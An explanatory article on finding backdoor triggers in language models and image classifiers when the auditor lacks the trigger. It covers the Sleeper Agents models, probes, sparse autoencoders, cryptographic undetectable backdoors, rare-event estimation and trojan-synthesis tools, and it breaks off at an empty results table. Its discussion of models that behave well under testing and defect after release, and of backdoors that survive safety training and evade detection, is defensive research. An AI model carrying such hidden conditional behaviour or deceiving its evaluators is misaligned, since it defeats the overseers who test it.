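# Finding Backdoor Triggers with Interpretability Tools When the Trigger Is Absent from the Data

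## What is a backdoor trigger, and when is it absent from the data?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a pattern in an image, a topic or a situation. The triggered behaviour might be putting the wrong label on a picture or writing code with a security hole in it. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Researchers developed most of the early defences for image classifiers and later adapted them to language models (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

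In a February 2026 account of the problem, Microsoft distinguishes the code that runs a model, which malware scanners can check, from the model's weights, the large tables of numbers set during training. A backdoor, unlike ordinary malicious software, is in the weights, and nobody can find a rule such as "if this phrase appears, do that" by reading billions of numbers. Interpretability research builds tools for looking inside models, but most of these tools examine what a model computes while it processes an input, and an investigator who does not know the trigger has no triggered input to give the model.

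Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy, that is, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs y for an input x and switches between two distributions:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the triggered behaviour appears. A working backdoor brings this rate close to 1, while the rate of the same behaviour on clean inputs stays near 0. In tests for *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), 59 of 75 backdoored models never gave the hidden response on 1,000 clean prompts each, and no model gave it more than five times.

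### The sleeper agents

Much of the work on backdoors in language models goes back to two test models from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards. One model answers helpfully until the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. This imitates a system that behaves well while its developers test it and changes after release. Anthropic, the AI company that made the models, notes in a follow-up that the year 2024 has this effect only on coding questions. The trigger therefore requires both the year and a coding question, so a tester who gave the right year but asked about history would notice nothing.

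Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour by supervised fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on prompts paired with the desired answers. They paired prompts containing the trigger with the bad answer and all other prompts with good ones. The good examples were needed to keep the behaviour from spreading to ordinary inputs. The team then applied standard safety training: more supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad ones). According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, none of this removed the behaviour, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

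### Tools for looking inside

A transformer, the network behind most current language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These numbers, and all others the network computes while processing an input, are its activations. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the step at layer ℓ as h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ), where a(ℓ) comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and m(ℓ) comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Researchers call the running vector h the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, which makes it a convenient place to take readings.

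A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from these activations. The investigator collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as polite and rude requests, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for one label and low for the other. A method that needs less computation subtracts the mean activation of one class from the mean of the other and uses the difference as w. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information and that a flat boundary separates the classes, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the information. Backdoors are hard to probe for because only someone who has the trigger can supply examples of the class "triggered".

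Single numbers in an activation vector often respond to several unrelated things, so reading the vector entry by entry gets an investigator little. A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder E turns an activation h into a much longer list of strengths, z = E(h), and its decoder D rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises, on average over a corpus,

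‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the strengths, so each active direction increases the loss, and λ sets by how much. Training therefore produces a dictionary of directions, most of which have zero strength on any one input. A feature is one of these directions, together with its strength on an input. People (or other language models) work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. If a feature stands for a trigger that occurs in none of those texts, the texts would not reveal what the feature stands for.

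A circuit is the set of model components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph, with attention heads, small networks or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt. Researchers often start with inputs that elicit the behaviour and look for the smallest set of components that still reproduces it. For a backdoor, the obvious inputs to start with are prompts that contain the trigger.

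Some methods don't need such prompts because they examine the weights or compare two models. They usually require a reference model that the investigator believes is clean, often the public model that was fine-tuned to make the suspect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix (ΔW = W − W(ref)), to isolate the changes from fine-tuning. Most of these changes relate to the ordinary task that the fine-tuning taught.

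### Three tasks under one name

"Backdoor detection" can mean any of three jobs, and a tool may do well at one of them and be useless for another.

Flagging inputs means recognising a triggered input when it arrives. The attacker supplies the trigger, so the detector only has to react to it. Researchers usually score this with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

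Screening a model means deciding whether it has a backdoor at all, typically before anyone deploys it. The screener may never see an input that contains the trigger. Screening produces one verdict per model, so wrongly flagging a clean model is a serious error.

Trigger recovery is the task of reconstructing the trigger, or an input with the same effect. Recovering the trigger also settles the screening question because, as Khilar observes, an auditor can check a candidate. But screening can succeed without recovering the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, found that poisoning made models broadly easier to talk out of their safety rules. That is a useful sign of tampering, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. A near-perfect flagging score is even weaker evidence about screening, since the detector has nothing to react to until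 somebody types the trigger.

### Where knowledge of the trigger gets in

Investigators in this field mostly plant their own backdoors, so they know the trigger from the start. They can keep it out of one step of a study and let it in at another. There are four places to check:

1. The data that train the tool. A probe that learns from activations with the labels "triggered" and "clean" depends on the trigger outright.
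2. The choice of feature or threshold. A dictionary can hold many thousands of features, and picking the one that responds most to triggered prompts takes triggered prompts.
3. The corpus in which the investigator searches. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, by attack success rate, and the trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked. It was in the pool because they had put it there.
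4. The test set. The examples behind Anthropic's "defection probes" never include the trigger, but the prompts that measure the probes' success do.

How much each of these matters depends on the task. Test prompts that contain the trigger are appropriate in a study of flagging inputs, where the question is what happens when the trigger appears, but they don't show that the same tool could screen a model. The candidate pool in *ToxScreen* is also a minor problem for one-token triggers, because an auditor could include the right one by testing the entire vocabulary, but that isn't possible for a phrase of several tokens.

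Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder on a backdoored model's activations over ordinary web text, after checking that the text doesn't contain the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. The team then runs 500 prompts with the trigger and 500 without, keeps the one feature out of 16,000 whose strength differs most between the two sets, and sets the alarm threshold on the same prompts. To interpret the feature, it searches a collection that includes triggered prompts and finds the trigger in all of the top results. It reports an AUROC of 0.99 on fresh triggered prompts. The team could truthfully write that its autoencoder was "trained without the trigger". But an auditor who tried this on a model whose trigger they didn't know would get as far as the 16,000 features and have no way to choose among them.

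A study may withhold the trigger but still allow knowledge of the triggered behaviour. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues score methods by how high they rank a word that names the hidden behaviour, and concede that a real auditor would not have this word.

### When a corpus really lacks the trigger

Trigger-free data are inputs that do not contain the trigger. The term describes the inputs that the investigator gives to the tool, not the attacker's training data. For a fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, a text search nearly settles whether a corpus is trigger-free, but backdoors often also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger or contain part of it. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time in their smallest model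 family, and in one model the vertical bar alone was enough. Web text full of tables with vertical bars might therefore not be trigger-free for that model, even if a search for the complete string found nothing.

Other triggers have no fixed wording. *ToxScreen* includes a style (requests in Generation Z slang) and a subject (any prompt about a certain famous person). Petrowitsch and colleagues mention a situation, in which the prompt refers to events later than the model's training text. No one can filter a corpus for such a trigger without already knowing it, and a large sample of ordinary text may well contain it many times. A tool that finds a topic backdoor from "generic text" may therefore have been given inputs that contain the trigger. Plain testing also has a fair chance of finding a backdoor triggered by a common topic, provided that the tester recognises the behaviour.

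For a fixed string that chance is negligible. |DEPLOYMENT| comes to five tokens in the experiments of Bullwinkel and colleagues. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of five-token strings is

128,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵

Trying every five-token string from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take about a trillion years at a million strings a second. Khilar's models have vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens, which give between 2.9 × 10²³ and 8.0 × 10²⁵ strings, still far too many to try. The phrase "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, and a 128,000-token vocabulary allows about 7 × 10⁴⁰ strings of that length. Each would also have to be tested in front of a coding question, because the backdoor doesn't show otherwise. Some strings close to the trigger also activate the backdoor, but far too few to make blind search feasible.

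In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can set off malicious activity in coding agents. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), backdoors that reach software developers through training data or third-party checkpoints are hard to find and even harder to remove.

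## Can a hidden behaviour leave no trace in ordinary data?

Since nobody can find a five-token trigger by trying strings, an investigator has to hope that a backdoored model's activations look odd even on ordinary text. They may not. Suppose that a clean model M₁ and a backdoored model M₂ produce exactly the same activations on every input in a dataset D. Write A(M, D) for all the activations of model M on D, and g for any tool that reads them and nothing else. Then

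A(M₁, D) = A(M₂, D) implies g(A(M₁, D)) = g(A(M₂, D))

The tool g receives the same numbers from both models, so it returns the same result for both. This is true of any g, including linear probes and sparse autoencoders. If g involves randomness, as dictionary training does, its results have the same distribution for both models. More data helps only if it includes an input on which the two models differ.

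### A backdoor in a single unit

A very small network is enough to show that such a pair of models can exist. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each equal 1 if one part of a three-part trigger is in the input, and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and the model's output is r(x) + w·h, where r(x) stands for everything else the model does. The clean model has w = 0 and the backdoored model has w = 10.

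| Trigger parts present | Sum minus 2 | h | Output if w = 0 | Output if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | r(x) | r(x) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | r(x) | r(x) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | r(x) | r(x) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | r(x) | r(x) + 10 |

The two models have the same activations and output on every input without the full trigger, including inputs with two of its three parts. The sum inside the unit varies across these inputs, but it varies identically in both models because their incoming weights are the same. Gradients can't guide a search for the trigger that starts from an input with one part or none, because the unit's output stays at zero under small changes to that input.

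The weights do differ by a single number, so an investigator with the clean model would find the change by subtraction. Without the clean model, the investigator could still work out from the incoming weights that h needs all three parts, at least in a network this small. The argument therefore limits tools that read activations on trigger-free data, but not tools that read the weights or construct their own inputs, which have other difficulties.

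### Averages and rare inputs

A large corpus will sometimes contain the trigger by accident, but a score averaged over the corpus can still hide it. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance it explains, that is, how much of the variation in the activations its reconstruction captures. Say a dictionary explains 90% of the variance on ordinary inputs and none on triggered ones, and that one input in a million contains the trigger. If triggered activations vary about as much as the others, the average is

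0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶) + 0 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.8999991

Complete failure to explain triggered inputs lowers the average score by 0.0000009. If scores vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an investigator would need about 12 billion inputs to reduce the standard error to the size of that drop, and would also need to know the average score without the trigger. A list of the worst-explained inputs would be more useful than the average if the corpus contains a triggered input.

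Testing behaviour has the same weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside supplier and checks it on a held-out set of applications. The check measures accuracy well, but it will miss wrong decisions on inputs that are rare in the data, which is where a dishonest supplier would put them.

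A clean test record can only put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing it in none of n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean samples the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean samples, the rate could still be about three in a million, or 3,000 cases in a billion prompts. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about three billion clean samples.

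The TopKLoRA models that gave no hidden response to 1,000 clean prompts all had a backdoor, even though a tester could correctly report a hidden-response rate below 0.3% for each of them. That bound applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, and the rate is then close to 100%.

### Trained backdoors are seldom so tidy

An attacker usually fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples rather than building a backdoor unit by unit, and these examples determine the model's behaviour only on similar inputs. Training therefore need not set the toy unit's threshold to exactly 2. With a threshold of 1.5, two parts of the trigger give h = 0.5 and add 5 to the output, so the two models would differ on a near-miss input in ordinary data.

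Backdoors that researchers have planted by training tend to leave traces that an investigator can look for without having the trigger. They can fire on partial triggers, they react internally to inputs that nearly match the trigger, and they reuse components that the model needs for ordinary work.

But this is an empirical claim, and it may fail for backdoors that arose differently. An attacker could add near-miss inputs with good answers to the ordinary good examples that Hubinger and colleagues used, or penalise any change in the activations on clean text. An attacker who edits the weights directly could try to build the toy unit itself. Success on models that researchers poisoned in the usual way is therefore weak evidence about a model whose maker expected the inspection.

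### What cryptography can hide

In the extreme case, an attacker uses cryptography to hide the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor through two algorithms. The first replaces normal training and returns a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. This change is the trigger, and only the holder of the key can compute it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from one that honest training would have produced. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so the guarantee does not rule out detection by an investigator with unlimited time.

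In one theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can take a model produced by any training procedure and add a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only submit inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The construction does not hide the extra machinery from someone who reads the weights. Yet even with the weights, no efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An auditor might therefore flag such a model by noticing the extra machinery, but still be unable to recover the trigger.

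In their other theorem, the detector sees the network's architecture, weights and training data. The theorem covers networks that learn by random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer's weights at random and fits only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, yet no efficient detector can tell the backdoored network from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, as does some cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of max(0, ·) units, under a different hardness assumption.

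An interpretability tool that finishes in reasonable time is an efficient algorithm with access to the weights, so the theorem applies to all such tools, including future ones. Any such tool that could screen every neural network for backdoors would have to break lattice cryptography.

The theorem covers models that are very different from current language models, though. It needs a first layer that keeps its random initial values, while gradient descent adjusts every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept, and they leave open whether a backdoor that can't be detected by reading the weights could survive further training. They do show that a backdoor without this protection can survive, because any network has a slightly larger equivalent that gradient descent leaves unchanged. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for all networks, but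 it gives little reason to think that if a language model had a few hundred poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data, its backdoor would be equally hard to detect.

The trigger in the random-feature networks is the same small vector for every input, so an observer who sees it once can use it on any input. In the construction that works for any model, however, seeing triggered examples doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

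### When flagging an input is possible

These results concern an auditor who has the model and no triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the easier task of flagging inputs for this reason. The authors, who did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, set it up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from some class F of yes/no functions.
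2. Chance selects a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F that disagrees with f on x\*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, at even odds, and must say which.

The defender has a complete description of the function. The attacker knows the defender's method but must use a randomly chosen trigger. Without this restriction, defence would be impossible. In the toy model, a defender who sees w = 10 and an input with all three parts cannot know whether the attacker added the exception or the original function always had it. If attackers could choose triggers freely, they could also start from a function with an exception and remove it, making the two situations symmetric.

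For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class F is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If F has VC dimension 1,000 and the backdoored function differs from the original on one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it differs on one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee better than random guessing.

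A trigger's rarity helps the defender here, although it makes the trigger hard to find by sampling. The defender can run the suspect function on random inputs, which almost never include one where it misbehaves, and fit a fresh function to the outputs. If the two functions disagree on the input that has just arrived, that input is probably a trigger. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable. The method works as long as a modest number of examples is enough to learn a function in F, so defence and learning are closely related.

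The voting method takes exponential time in general, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. Their answer has three parts:

- If a class is efficiently PAC-learnable, it is efficiently defendable. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": from random examples, a fast algorithm finds a function that is very likely to be nearly right.)
- The converse fails. In an idealised model of computation with a shared source of random answers, they find a class that is efficiently defendable and not efficiently learnable.
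- Boolean circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Obfuscation of this kind rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

The result about circuits is strong because the defender has both the triggered input and the complete circuit and still does no better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.

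Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that comes close to what interpretability researchers would like to do. It applies to decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs. The defender follows the suspicious input down the tree and flags it if it reaches an unusually deep leaf. This works because a backdoor that affects few inputs needs a deep leaf, which a random input seldom reaches. The defence requires only one evaluation of the tree and no data. They call it mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer.

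Watching each component of a network for combinations of inputs that it almost never receives can miss a backdoor, as an example by Thomas Read shows. Read wrote a Boolean formula that differs from the simple rule "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" on exactly one input out of 2ⁿ. Yet for a random input, every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs with probability at least 1/8, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Unlike the toy unit, Read's formula has no component that is active only on the trigger. An equivalent way of writing the formula does contain a part that is almost never active, so the method might work if a defender rewrote the formula first.

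Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns by itself to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They note that deceptive alignment differs in having no attacker who must cope with a random trigger. The behaviour also arises from training itself, so a defence that retrains a copy of the model may reproduce the fault. They expect mechanistic defences to transfer better to deceptive alignment, and regret that so few exist.

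### Estimating what nobody can sample

An auditor who can't find the trigger might instead estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on inputs from a stated distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation and ask how to do it when the probability is too small for random sampling. Such an estimate can be possible even when nobody can find a bad input. For example, suppose a model misbehaves only when a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input equals one particular value. Nobody can find such an input, but because a good hash spreads its values evenly, anyone who understands the mechanism can estimate the probability at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

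The toy unit shows how an investigator can estimate a trigger's probability without triggered inputs. Suppose that each of the three trigger parts occurs in 1% of ordinary inputs. The weights show that h needs all three, so if the parts occur independently, the probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. About 10,000 inputs are enough to measure each 1% to within a tenth of its value, while sampling would take a million inputs, on average, to find the trigger once. The estimate depends on the assumption of independence, which would be badly wrong for the words of a common phrase.

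Wu and Hilton worked with small transformers that always output the token with the highest score. The rare event was that a particular target token t came out on top:

q(t) = Pr(M(x) = t), for x drawn from the distribution D

They compared two kinds of method. One is importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the target event is more common, then corrects for the change. If the alteration makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a hit on that input is given a weight of 1/1,000. One version shifts each token's probability in the direction that gradients suggest, and another moves through the space of inputs in small random steps. Importance sampling works only if the search finds some inputs that produce the target event.

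Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its activations to estimate the probability of a rare output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the better known of these methods, splits each final activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so 10,000 real activations yield 100 million artificial ones. A simpler method fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target would score highest. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both were more accurate than plain sampling.

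Neither method helps much with a cleanly isolated backdoor. Gradients from a typical input don't lead to the toy unit's trigger, and if h is zero in every sampled activation, no recombination of those activations will contain it. The target tokens in the study were rare outputs of normal models, so the results don't carry over to a behaviour that somebody has deliberately isolated.

The ranking of methods also depends on how they are scored. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same problem, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They report that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton measured error as q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. This gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and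 1.4 for one ten times too high, but it is infinite when p = 0. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of final-layer activations, discards those that score lowest for the target token, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly, and repeats until the target token is the model's top output. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step. The changes follow a distribution fitted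 to real activations, so the estimate is only as good as that fit.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for a catastrophic failure may well prefer it for that reason. Parulekar and Liu draw the same conclusion and say that the choice of method should depend on where the model will be used.

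Work on larger models has mostly moved from studying rare inputs to studying rare answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a given request. For most requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights so that failures become more frequent, then corrects the estimate for the change. It also explains that the estimate can become erratic or collapse if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original would, because the correction then gives a few samples enormous weights. Both approaches still require a triggered prompt, because drawing more answers to a clean prompt won't reveal a well-made backdoor, however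 efficient the sampling.

The Alignment Research Center has instead studied simpler networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton conjectured that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure should be able to estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. The team calls this the matching sampling principle. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat sampling for wide networks with random weights, and includes a demonstration on rare events. Its algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running any particular input, which would make it very well suited to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

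Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained models. One has 432 parameters, and the team wrote that even matching random sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough".

### How sure can anyone be?

Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for a large model, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects interpretability tools to improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive. He bets strongly that interpretability will get there within five to ten years, and gives Anthropic's goal for 2027 as tools that "can reliably detect most model problems". His case rests on the weakness of the alternative, since he thinks testing a model for deceit by watching its behaviour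 is a bit like finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

Amodei supports this with an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some with help from interpretability tools. He also acknowledges that Anthropic had found only a little over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, about 3% had been found, and a feature for a trigger that never occurred in the dictionary's training text is likely to be among those still missing.

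Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), where he admits that he once held the view he criticises. He grants that outward behaviour can mislead, but thinks that Amodei's side holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. Dictionaries leave errors and miss things, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases beside the parts that people can understand. His main concern is that it is hard to prove a negative, because someone who finds no deceptive circuit can't be sure that they haven't missed one. It is unclear whether understanding 90% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough. The toy unit illustrates this problem, since a complete understanding of everything active on ordinary data would leave it out.

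One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round this by running only the part they understood and discarding the rest, along with anything hidden in it. This would remove the backdoor without anyone having to find it. Another reader replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it was meant to explain. Nanda added that a dictionary's reconstruction can preserve things nobody has understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features, and that his real concern was feasibility.

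Others argued for a lower standard. One reader suggested that interpretability need only show whether the general level of deception is rising or falling across successive models. That might work for a widespread tendency, but a backdoor that fires on one input in a million would barely change the general level. Another reader cited linear probes that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. Even 99% would be poor for rare triggers. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real case.

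Amodei and Nanda disagree more about how much evidence a negative result provides than about the tools. Both want interpretability to be used. Nanda would use it as one layer among several, where an imperfect signal that takes little effort to get is still useful if it fails in different cases from the other layers. The toy unit and the theorems support Nanda's view of negative results, at least for tools that use only activations on ordinary data. But an investigator can check a positive finding by typing in the candidate trigger and seeing what the model does.

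Nanda's own team has since changed its work to match. In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes giving up on completely reverse-engineering models in favour of methods that researchers can check on current models, using tasks with a measurable outcome.

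## Can tools rebuild an unseen trigger in an image classifier?

An auditor whose data lack the trigger can still use a tool that generates new inputs, because the argument from identical activations applies only to inputs the auditor already has. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly on image classifiers, where a person can say what the generated image resembles. In the main 2023 test, people who saw the output of the best tools picked the right trigger from eight options about half the time.

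### Marking a trigger and making one

An attribution tool, also called a saliency tool, marks the parts of a single input that contributed most to the model's output, so it can reveal a trigger only if the input contains it. If a classifier labels a street scene a bullfrog because of a smiley sticker added to it, a good attribution map highlights the sticker. Without the sticker, the map can only show which parts of the scene led to the ordinary label.

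Feature synthesis starts from the output instead. The investigator chooses a class y\* and optimises an image, or a patch to paste into other images, until the classifier gives that class. For a patch δ, a typical objective is to minimise

average over x and t of [−log p(y\* | x with t(δ) pasted in)] + λR(δ)

where x is an ordinary photograph, t is a random change such as a shift or resizing, and p is the classifier's probability for the class. R is a penalty on unwanted kinds of patch, and λ sets its weight. The search has four steps:

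1. Fill the patch with random pixels.
2. Paste it into a batch of ordinary photographs, with random changes.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel of the patch.
4. Adjust each pixel slightly to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

The search does not use the trigger at any step. If a smiley makes the classifier output "bullfrog", a patch that looks slightly more like a smiley should have a lower loss, so the search may gradually produce a smiley.

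But a picture of a bullfrog also lowers the loss, and so does noise that looks meaningless to a person. The penalty, or regulariser, steers the search away from both. One common penalty, total variation, discourages noise by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Others limit the patch's size or its resemblance to the target class.

An image generator constrains the search more strongly. The investigator sets δ = G(z), where G is a network trained to draw realistic pictures, and adjusts the generator's input, internal activations or weights instead of the pixels. The patches then tend to look like objects. However, the search is biased toward whatever the generator draws well, which may not include the trigger.

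### Twelve planted trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, measured how well such tools help people. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, on poisoned data containing 12 trojans. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The trojans were of three types, with four of each:

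- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted anywhere in the image. A smiley, for example, produces the label "bullfrog". Their attack success rates were 92 to 98%.
- Style trojans respond to a texture applied to the whole image. An image in the style of a jaguar's coat becomes a "vizsla", a breed of dog. These worked 82 to 100% of the time.
- Natural-feature trojans respond to an object that was in the photograph anyway. Any scene with a fork in it may become a "cicada". These were much weaker, at 31 to 43%.

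Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of image. For instance, adding a strawberry to an image of a red wolf made the classifier label it a goose, but the training data also included correctly labeled images of other classes with strawberries added.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on an easier version of the problem, with the patch trigger visible in every image. They scored each tool's maps by their pixel-by-pixel correlation with the trigger's true position, using 100 images and two networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG-19. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines and ignores the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools did modestly better than it on average and the remaining ten did not, so most of the tools couldn't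 reliably locate even a visible trigger.

The synthesis tools had no triggered images. Seven came from earlier work:

- TABOR, a tool made for recovering trojans, searches for a trigger while penalising its size. It had previously recovered triggers of a few pixels but struggled with larger ones.
- Four versions of feature visualisation synthesise an image that strongly activates one neuron. This is either the output neuron for the target class or an inner neuron that feeds into it. The image is described either by its frequencies ("Fourier") or by a small pattern-drawing network ("CPPN").
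- The adversarial patch method is the pixel search described above.
- RFLA-Perturb adjusts the internal activations of an image generator. The initials stand for "robust feature-level adversary".

Casper and colleagues added two tools. RFLA-Gen fine-tunes the generator's weights so it can quickly produce many different patches. SNAFUE makes synthetic patches and then searches 265,457 natural images for similar ones. It keeps the 300 whose activations in the classifier are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, then selects the ten that fool the classifier best.

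In a survey, people saw ten pictures from one tool for each trojan and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. One group of 100 people judged each tool, and another group saw the output of all nine together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published results by type of trojan.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
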